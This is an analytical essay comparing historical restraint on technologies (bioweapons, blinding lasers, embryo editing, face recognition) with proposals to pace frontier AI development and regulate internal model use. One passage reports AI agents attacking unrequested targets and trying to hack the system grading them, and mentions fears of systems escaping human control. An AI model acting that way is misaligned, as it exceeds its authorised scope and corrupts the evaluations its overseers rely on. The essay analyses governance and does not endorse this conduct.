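Restraint is easier when a substitute exists, because less is lost by giving the technology up. The United States had nuclear weapons in place of biological ones, armies had dazzlers in place of blinding lasers, and most couples at risk of passing on a disease can have their embryos tested instead of edited. But substitutes don't always prevent use. The Soviet Union developed biological weapons even though it had nuclear ones. He Jiankui edited embryos even though the couples in his trial could have protected their children from HIV by other means, because those means would not have made him the first person to edit a baby.

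### The number of capable actors

The number of actors with a capability is by itself a poor guide to whether restraint will hold, although restraint should be easier when there are few. Virtually any industrial nation could have made biological agents, but few seem to have done so. Very few companies could build a model like Mythos Preview in April 2026, yet one of them matched it on some tests within 23 days.

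How far a single defection spreads the technology matters more. One defector can make software widely available, but a weapon or a medical procedure usually becomes common only after many defections. The Soviet biological weapons programme armed only the Soviet Union, and He Jiankui's experiment led to three births. Anyone else who wanted a biological weapon or an edited child still had to do the work. When two students posted their copy of GPT-2, and when Stability AI published Stable Diffusion, they gave the capability to everyone with a suitable computer.

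### Visibility, penalties and stigma

Visibility deters violations only if someone who sees them is willing to act. An army that blinded large numbers of soldiers with lasers would struggle to hide it, and other governments would condemn it. Meta removed most of its face recognition code one day after WIRED described it. But Clearview has sold its product openly for years because its police customers are willing to buy it. Restraint can also hold when violations are hard to detect, as most states seem to have obeyed the biological weapons ban.

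Legal penalties worked best on people and companies with something to lose, which is why the Illinois privacy law restrained Facebook more than Clearview. He Jiankui went to prison, and no other scientist has announced a birth from an edited embryo. But the laser protocol has held without a penalty, and in the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, the government penalised the company that was holding back.

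Stigma, like the treaties, can be evaded through secrecy. The Soviet leadership avoided condemnation for years by hiding its programme. Stigma can also fade when the people who enforce it lose influence, as Google's employees did after 2018. It can fade, too, when they turn to other matters, which Meta hoped its critics would do before it launched face recognition.

### Exit conditions

A clear exit condition does little to make restraint last. The two longest restraints in the table, on biological weapons and blinding lasers, have none. An exit condition has more effect on how a restraint ends, and it is crucial who judges whether the condition has been met. Microsoft left the decision to Congress and is still waiting for a law on face recognition. Anthropic judged its own safeguards and was satisfied after nine weeks.

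The 1974 pause on recombinant DNA had the best condition for ending a pause of any of the case histories, because scientists could meet it themselves but had to agree publicly that they had met it.

### Conditions that travel together

Eight cases are too few to show how much each condition contributes. Seven conditions that are each either present or absent can combine in 128 ways, and the cases cover at most eight of them. The conditions also tended to occur together. The two weapons had low value, substitutes, stigma and a treaty, while Google's chatbots had high commercial value, several capable developers, little stigma and no law against them. These cases therefore can't establish whether the laser ban was due to stigma or to the weapon's low value.

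Some of the conditions also cause one another. A good substitute lowers a technology's value almost by definition. Campaigns that create stigma also produce laws, and He Jiankui suffered public disgrace and a criminal conviction at nearly the same time. The kind of technology is also hard to separate from the other conditions, because states and scientists restrained weapons and embryo editing, while companies restrained software.

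The closest case to a controlled comparison is xAI's voice cloning, which the company sells everywhere in the United States except Illinois. The product, its value and the company's rivals are the same in Illinois as elsewhere, so the most likely cause is the state's biometric privacy law. This is good evidence that a penalty can keep an established company out of a market, but it isn't evidence about how a company with no assets to seize would respond.

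### Geoengineering, nuclear power and challenge trials

Three studies by AI Impacts, a research group, cover technologies that were very valuable to society, so they might separate low value from the other explanations for restraint. Jeffrey Heninger researched all three, and his colleague Korzekwa (2023) draws lessons from them in *What we’ve learned so far from our technological temptations project*.

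Spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere would cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year and bring global benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by mid-century, according to AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023). No country had tried it when the study appeared. Climate scientists long had a taboo against writing about the idea, and journals published only one or two papers on it a year. Paul Crutzen, an influential climate scientist, broke the taboo in 2006, and by 2009 journals were publishing more than 50 a year. Researchers have planned two outdoor experiments since 2010, but opponents stopped both. The restraint sustains itself because governments will not deploy the technology without evidence that the risks are small, and opponents block the experiments that could provide that evidence.

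The nuclear study in the same series, AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), compares countries that made different choices about the same technology. France gets about 70 percent of its electricity from reactors. Italy shut all four of its plants after Chernobyl, and Germany decided to close its plants after Fukushima. The United States never banned nuclear power, but regulators tightened the rules until reactors begun in the late 1970s cost nine times as much as those begun in the 1960s. Closing half of Germany's reactors is estimated to have added $3.4 billion a year in operating costs and climate damage and caused about 1,100 early deaths a year from air pollution. The benefit, in avoided waste and accident risk, was $0.2 billion a year.

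In a human challenge trial, doctors deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine quickly. Korzekwa thinks such trials might have made Covid vaccines available more than a month sooner, but nobody ran one until regulators had approved several vaccines. Researchers still start only about 30 challenge trials a year, or 2 percent of all infectious disease trials, according to PharmaVoice.

Korzekwa concludes that social norms can hold back a valuable technology, especially when regulators enforce them, and embryo editing supports this conclusion. The laser ban shows that a norm can also hold without enforcement, at least for a weapon of limited use. But Korzekwa mentions the Soviet biological weapons programme as an example of what governments will do if they expect to keep it secret.

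He also thinks scientists have unusual influence early in a technology's development, and that one prestigious person can shift a norm. The cases support this, but they also show that breaking a taboo can strengthen it. When Crutzen, who had high standing, broke a taboo by publishing an argument, others followed him. He Jiankui experimented on children in secret, which gave other scientists good reason to keep their distance, and his peers became firmer in defending the taboo he had broken.

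Korzekwa thinks past disasters can sustain opposition for decades. But people have to know about a disaster and its cause. Germany gave up nuclear power after the Fukushima accident, although Japan's government has attributed only one death to radiation from it. The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk killed dozens of people, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, which allowed the biological weapons programme to continue.

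The eight cases contradict Korzekwa's conclusion that limiting deployment also slows development. His reason was that builders learn to make reactors cheaper and safer by building them, but software developers can learn a great deal without selling anything. For example, Google greatly enlarged its chatbot before the public could use it, and Anthropic made discoveries in cryptography with a model it was withholding.

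Korzekwa's largest doubt is about who would have received the benefits. AI Impacts estimates that a large country that deployed geoengineering would gain roughly $10 billion a year, at most 1 percent of the global benefit. A drug company would not have been paid for most of the lives that an earlier vaccine would have saved. These technologies were valuable to the world but perhaps not to anyone in a position to deploy them, so the three studies do not fully separate the effects of low value and strong norms either. Resistance to a technology may weaken once a rich buyer can collect the benefits, which would fit recent events in nuclear power. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes technology companies forming partnerships with start-ups and developers that want to build new reactors.

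### The arithmetic of many actors

Suppose that each of N actors independently has a 5 percent chance of defecting. The chance that nobody defects is 0.95 to the power N, which is 77 percent for 5 actors, slightly under half for 14 and 8 percent for 50. If the 5 percent is a yearly risk, the chance that five actors all hold back for ten years is the same as the chance that fifty all hold back for one. For fifty actors to match the 77 percent chance that five have, each would have to cut its risk to about 0.5 percent.

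A defector need not be selfish or reckless. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group of people who all want what is best for everyone and can each act alone. In one of their examples, four governments were thought to know how to design a hydrogen bomb in the 1970s, and all kept the design secret. The staff of The Progressive, an American magazine, worked it out and published it because they sincerely believed that nuclear secrecy did more harm than good.

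In their model an action has a true value V, which is negative if the action is harmful. Each agent estimates V with a random error and acts if the estimate is above zero, so the action goes ahead if even the most optimistic agent favors it. If F is the cumulative distribution of the errors, one agent wrongly acts with probability 1 − F(−V), and at least one of N agents does so with probability 1 − F(−V)^N. Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution and the action is harmful by one standard deviation of those errors. The chance that a single agent acts is then 16 percent, but the chance that at least one does is about 50 percent with four agents and 58 percent with five. The 5 percent risk used above corresponds to a more harmful action, with V about 1.64 standard deviations below zero. Even then, the chance that at least one of fifty agents acts is about 92 percent.

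The unilateralist's curse depends on agents who trust their own judgment without asking why nobody else has acted. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers agents who do ask. An agent's choice matters only if all the others have declined, and their refusal is evidence that the action is bad. Suppose 15 researchers are each deciding whether to publish a risky paper, and each has a 75 percent chance of judging it correctly. If the paper is harmful and they all follow their own impressions, there is a 99 percent chance that somebody will publish it. In the post's equilibrium, a researcher who likes the paper publishes it only about 15 percent of the time, which lowers the risk to 43 percent. A majority vote would lower it to less than 2 percent.

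Collective decisions are therefore very valuable, and Bostrom and colleagues cite the recombinant DNA pause as a successful one. They admit that deferring to the group has a drawback, since by that rule Daniel Ellsberg should not have leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret American history of the Vietnam War. Several scientists in the embryo case knew what He Jiankui was planning, but none of them went public, which would also have been a unilateral act.

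The same arithmetic applies to vetoes. If each of the roughly 180 parties to the Biological Weapons Convention had an independent 5 percent chance of blocking an agreement, the chance of consensus would be about 1 in 10,000. Governments were able to reach consensus on blinding lasers because they bargained and changed the text to meet objections.

Independence fails in other ways as well:

- Actors copy each other's restraint, as AI21 did when it followed OpenAI's schedule for GPT-2. If all the actors moved together, the chance that none defected would be 95 percent however many there were.
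- They also copy each other's defections. Google released Bard because ChatGPT was already out, so one release raised the chance of the next.
- Some actors are much likelier to defect than others. If nine actors would never defect and a tenth has an even chance of doing so, the average risk is still 5 percent, but restraint holds only 50 percent of the time. Ten identical actors would manage 60 percent.
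- Capabilities tend to arrive together. Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in widely used cryptography within months of each other, so the number of actors can rise quickly.

The formula shows how fast risk grows with the number of actors, but it cannot forecast any of the eight cases, because nobody knows the real probabilities and the actors were watching one another.

### Delay and replication lag

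If one actor withholds a capability for D months and another offers an equivalent after L months, the capability is scarce for whichever period is shorter.

| Capability | Withheld for (D) | Replication lag (L) | Scarce for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's face search | 15 years so far | About 5 years | About 5 years |
| Google's chatbots | 38 months | 32 months | 32 months |
| Full GPT-2 | 9 months | 6 months | 6 months |
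| Mythos Preview, on some tests | 9 weeks | At most 23 days | At most 23 days |
| OpenAI's voice cloning | 21 months | None | Not at all |

The lag was the shorter period in every row, so these companies could not have kept the capability scarce by waiting longer. They could only have tried to lengthen the lag, for instance by publishing less or persuading rivals to wait. OpenAI did persuade several groups that had copied GPT-2, whereas Google published much of the method behind face search. The recombinant DNA pause, by contrast, held until the Asilomar conference about seven months later, so the scientists themselves decided when it would end.

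Both numbers are less precise than they appear. A rival's product is seldom an exact equivalent, and the original holder keeps improving its own, as Anthropic did with the later version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested. A capability can also stay scarce for some people after others have gained access to it. Voice cloning, for example, could stay scarce for ChatGPT users who would never have looked for a separate tool.

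### What the time was used for

Only the laser ban seems to have stopped a technology everywhere, though only for use in war. The restraints on biological weapons and embryo editing stopped most actors but not all. Google's refusal to sell face search, OpenAI's restraint on voice cloning and Anthropic's limits on military uses each kept one company out of a market that others served. The remaining restraints delayed deployment, and their value depends on what people did with the extra time.

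Biologists used their seven-month pause in 1974 and 1975 to prepare safety rules. OpenAI spent nine months measuring how convincing GPT-2's articles were and how well software could detect them. This work taught researchers something but protected few readers. Amazon gave Congress a year to regulate police use of face recognition, but Congress passed no law. The five years before FindFace appeared were also largely wasted, since no federal law on face search followed.

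Project Glasswing had a more definite task. In an August 2026 letter, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies called the period before attackers catch up a "defenders' window", according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). Some defenders used it well. Anthropic reported that by late May Palo Alto Networks had put out a release with more than five times its usual number of patches. A serious flaw took two weeks to fix on average, so even a 23-day lead was long enough to fix one but far too short to fix them all. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed flaws, all thought to be serious, to the software's maintainers.

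Access to the strongest model, Mythos Preview, was not the main limit on how quickly software flaws were patched. Business customers patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model on general sale. By then, open-source maintainers had fixed 97 of the flaws that Anthropic had found with Mythos Preview and disclosed to them. Anthropic attributed the difference largely to open-source projects' reliance on volunteers.

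The cryptographic weaknesses will take longer to deal with. The delay will have been too short even for Anthropic and OpenAI, which knew about the weaknesses first, if someone else finds and uses them before the two companies have replaced their own vulnerable systems.

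## What the record implies for frontier AI

People who want limits on frontier AI cite biological weapons and embryo editing as evidence that societies can choose not to deploy a powerful technology. Their opponents reply that AI is worth far more to its owners than either of those was.

### The argument from history

Grace (2022), of AI Impacts, argued for restraint in *Let's think about slowing down AI* when many people worried about AI thought that trying to slow it down would be futile and extreme. She listed valuable fields in which she thought concerns about safety or ethics had drastically slowed research or use, including nuclear power, human cloning and gene drives (which spread an altered gene through a wild population). By her account, American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide.

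She also argued that economic pressure is weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to develop penicillin as a drug until 1939. The delay supports her narrower point that great value doesn't guarantee quick adoption, but it is not a case of restraint, because nobody decided to hold penicillin back.

Grace also does not think restraint requires a world government. Countries have barely pursued genetic modification of people, even though it might make them more competitive and they have no explicit agreement to refrain. In the 1940s the physicist Leo Szilard and his colleagues kept nuclear research out of the journals so that it would not help Germany. Grace suggested that AI laboratories could also publish less and agree in advance on when to pause. She criticised treating a delay as worthless because it cannot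 last forever. The recombinant DNA pause supports her view, since it lasted seven months and produced safety rules.

In a follow-up, *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity*, Grace (2023) disputed the comparison with an arms race. One side can win an arms race, but the winner of an AI race might be the AI itself. A government that believed this would have little reason to race, but rival governments would all have to believe it before anyone could prove it.

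In *Close the Gates* (2024), the physicist Anthony Aguirre calls for indefinite hard limits on the computation used to train any one neural network and on how fast the network runs. The first limit would stop developers from making much more capable models, and the second would stop them from running models much faster than human thought. Training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, took about 10^25 arithmetic operations. Leaked figures suggest that it used about 560 trillion operations for each token, or fragment of a word. Matching the speed of human thought takes about seven tokens a second, or roughly 4 × 10^15 operations a second for such a model.

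Aguirre argues that weaker systems could provide nearly all the benefits people want from AI. If he is right, they are the kind of substitute that made other restraints easier. His historical examples are weaker support for his case, because they include human germline engineering and advanced biological weapons, and both restraints had violators. He Jiankui's breach led to three births, whereas Aguirre thinks superhuman systems would improve themselves and almost inevitably escape human control. The limit he proposes would therefore have to be obeyed more consistently than the precedents he cites.

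Developers have also passed the point where he wanted them to stop, which was significantly beyond the best models of September 2024. His 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human* still called for limits on computation. In September 2026 two members of Congress, Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar, introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. R Street Institute's *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026) objects that it would give the government comprehensive control over AI and advanced computing. This is a real drawback of a hard limit, because enforcing one would require monitoring who uses large amounts of computing power.

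### Value, generality and military use

The opposing argument starts with how much more money is at stake in AI. The laser contract that the Pentagon gave up in 1995 was worth $16.8 million. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Anthropic has claimed a potential market of $30 trillion.

AI is also hard to ban because it is general-purpose. Negotiators were able to ban blinding lasers while letting armies keep lasers for aiming. But Anthropic attributed Mythos Preview's hacking ability to its general skill at coding and reasoning, which is much of what customers pay for.

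Governments want AI for defence too, and the Pentagon punished a supplier that set limits on the use of its AI. *AIPolitics 29* (Saunders, 2026) reports that the speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, opposed a moratorium in September 2026 and warned about China. Even Anthropic's chief executive, who wants the industry to slow down, opposes a halt. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build it first.

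Supporters of restraint can reply that a rule for AI could be as narrow as the laser ban. A government could restrict the use of AI to improve AI without restricting its use in medicine or office software. The sceptics' best answer is that improving AI is among the most valuable uses to the companies, because it helps decide which of them will have the best model next year. Societies have slowed other valuable technologies, such as human challenge trials, but those offered little profit to anyone who could deploy them, whereas AI developers profit directly from their models.

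The sceptics are right that none of the historical cases involved a technology this valuable to the people who would have to hold it back. That is a strong reason not to expect companies to give up frontier AI voluntarily and for good. It is a weaker objection to delays of a few months, which companies have accepted several times, and to laws that bind every competitor, like the Illinois privacy law.

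### Large data centres, easily copied models

Frontier AI is in one respect easier to monitor than biological weapons, because training the largest models takes specialised chips and enormous data centres that few companies can afford. Satellites can photograph the data centres, and chipmakers and power companies know who their customers are. Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, could by contrast pass for an ordinary drug maker.

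A photograph of a data centre doesn't show what its computers are doing. The same chips can answer customers' questions in the morning and train a new model at night. Inspectors would need access to the company's records and staff to tell the difference.

The small number of companies should make an agreement easier to negotiate, but none has a long lead. Amodei says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). He also thinks they are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). A company that delays a release on its own for longer than its lead will probably see a rival release an equivalent.

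A developer also needs considerably less computation, Aguirre notes, if it starts from an existing model or uses one to train another. A limit on computation may therefore stop the first company from reaching a dangerous capability but fail to stop a later one that builds on its work. Open weights make this problem worse because once a developer has published them, nobody can recall the copies, and people can remove the safeguards, as they did with Stable Diffusion. Restraint on a capability therefore has to begin before anyone publishes the weights of a model that has it.

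### A withheld model can build its successor

A company that withholds a model from customers can still use it to develop the next one. The model can write code for experiments, run them, analyse the results and produce training data, and its successor can then do the same work better. If each generation shortens the wait for the next, progress speeds up even when the company releases nothing. This process is called recursive self-improvement.

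Parekh divides the automation of AI research into three stages. In the first, people do the research with AI's help. In the second, AI does most of the research under human supervision, and in the third it designs, trains and tests its successor alone. He places the industry in the second stage. Amodei agrees that models cannot yet build their successors without people, but thinks they may be able to soon. In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

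A company that withholds a frontier model can still use it to help build the next one. The older cases had nothing comparable. A stockpile of anthrax does not help anyone design a better weapon, and Google's unreleased chatbots did not build their successors. Withholding a frontier model could even speed up research, since the company can use the computing power that customers would have taken. It also leaves fewer outsiders able to find the model's faults.

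A model can also do harm before its developer sells it. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes an incident involving OpenAI and the company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading their performance. The damage was minimal, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A failure like this can happen during testing.

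VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, report that many staff at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer think it is safe to release their companies' strongest models, and that some would stop training new models altogether. If these employees are right about the danger, keeping the models from the public addresses only part of it.

### The July letter and Amodei's plan

Proposals to restrain what companies do internally multiplied in 2026. In June Anthropic urged AI laboratories, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown if models began building their successors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*). On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). Its signatories eventually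 numbered 1,171 and included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026).

The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, because no company or country wanted to slow down alone. They did not ask for a slowdown itself. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed to help establish common knowledge that coordination might be needed. Such knowledge is useful because a company has little reason to offer to wait if it thinks its rivals never would. The letter could help create a shared norm, but it contains no limit, penalty or exit condition.

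In his September essay, Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, common limits among companies in democracies, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He thought slowing down had made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour, but that researchers could now use the time. He estimated that "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

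On 30 November he outlined a law for companies at or near the frontier. Parekh lists its five parts:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models and could block releases and internal training.
- Outside evaluators would have access like that of employees, as some bank supervisors do.
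- Companies would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days.
- Above certain levels of capability, companies could not train or deploy a model without matching gains in safety and security.

The plan would supply three things that voluntary restraint usually lacked: outsiders who can see violations, penalties, and an outside judge of whether the company may proceed. Its weakest part is the exit condition. A 60-day wait ends on a clear date even if the model is still unsafe, while "matching" gains in safety would be hard to measure. An American law also would not bind Chinese developers.

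Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days. The wait is short because Anthropic is acting alone, whereas a legal wait would also hold back its rivals. During the 14 days, Anthropic may use the model for safety and security research but not to make future models more capable. Outsiders will struggle to check this because an experiment that makes a model more reliable may also make it more capable. They have the same difficulty distinguishing defensive from offensive biological research. The evaluators inside the company could help if they see enough of the work.

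Anthropic also postponed the main training of its next model from November to January at the earliest. It says it has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress. It has paused general releases of new frontier models until its safeguards against misuse improve. These are substantial steps, but the company will again decide for itself when to resume.

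The waiting period may gain less time than Amodei hopes. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) adds the wait to a published forecasting model of how AI research might accelerate. In that forecast, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. The exact figures depend on a speculative forecast, but the reason is convincing. A wait could still be useful if testers find a dangerous fault before the company starts using the new AI model.

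The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), thinks the industry should stop altogether. He compares the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon.

### Sacks's charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that powerful companies would shape the rules to benefit themselves. He argued that a large laboratory with one family of models can afford the fixed costs of compliance, but businesses that make many small custom models cannot.

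Sacks had raised a related objection in October to a draft bill that he said Anthropic had written. The bill treated any model trained with more than 10^25 operations as a frontier model, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Sacks said this definition would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. He has a point, because GPT-4 required roughly 10^25 operations and computing gets cheaper every year.

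Lawmakers could answer much of this objection by exempting companies with low revenue. But a small company can cause a lot of harm, as Clearview showed when it sold facial recognition that Google had chosen not to sell. VandeHei and Allen note that AI safety advocates also worry about smaller models that people can download and customise. A threshold based on tests of what a model can do would be better than one based on revenue or computation alone, but someone would have to test small companies' models too.

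The suspicion about motives is reasonable. Karpf points out that Amodei's company is winning the race it wants to slow, and a slowdown could preserve its lead. But Karpf, unlike Sacks, objects to the industry policing itself and thinks regulation can change companies' incentives. Amodei's stake in the rules is a good reason for other people to write them, but it doesn't show that the rules are unnecessary.

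Sacks told Amodei in September that Anthropic could slow down without anyone's permission. Anthropic can slow down on its own, but other companies could then take its place, as OpenAI did at the Pentagon. The companies may need legal protection to slow down together, because American competition law limits agreements between rivals. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination would be legally difficult without government support.

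The US government has preferred voluntary measures. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported in September that neither Trump nor Congress was rushing to act. On 29 September the companies signed an accord at the White House to police themselves. VandeHei and Allen report that Congress had passed no new law by early December.

### What existing laws require

Some state and European laws already apply. None makes a developer ask permission before it releases a model, and none makes it release one.

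California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model when they release it, and tell the state about critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. Even a developer that withholds its model must cover risks from internal use in its framework and regularly send the state summaries of its assessments of those risks. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. Similar protection might have helped the scientists who knew about He Jiankui's plans.

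SB 53 therefore makes internal deployment somewhat more visible. But the company writes its own framework, and fines of up to $1 million per violation are small for a firm of this size. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties on companies above the same revenue threshold. It gives them only 72 hours to report a critical incident, and fines for a first violation also reach $1 million. Both laws could expose a broken promise, but neither sets a level of danger at which a company must stop.

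The European Union's AI Act has stronger penalties. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, protect them from theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to restrict a model's sale and fine its developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act does less to regulate models that a company withholds. Most of its duties apply to models on the European market, and it exempts much of the research and testing before a sale. A developer that used a model only to build its successor might therefore have few obligations to the Commission until it sold the successor. American companies can also delay a European launch while still using the model at home.

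### The proposed Manchester Compact

On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a global agreement that humans must always control AI. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the call. Burnham's office said Britain would use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

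The G20 is a sensible place to start because its members include the United States and China, where most leading developers are based. A G20 agreement could make it embarrassing for a government to let companies run AI systems without human control, and independent checks could reveal violations. But G20 commitments are not legally binding, and Britain has not said what penalties a country would face.

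"Human control" could also become as vague as the "broad societal consensus" that the 2015 summit required for embryo editing. An engineer who approves thousands of lines of AI-written code without understanding them is formally in control. To limit recursive self-improvement, governments would have to say which decisions a person must make and let outsiders check that a person had made them. The Soviet Union refused comparable inspections for biological weapons, and neither Washington nor Beijing has agreed to open its AI laboratories to the other. According to Amodei, the White House has taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help contain an accident, but it would not slow AI development in either country.
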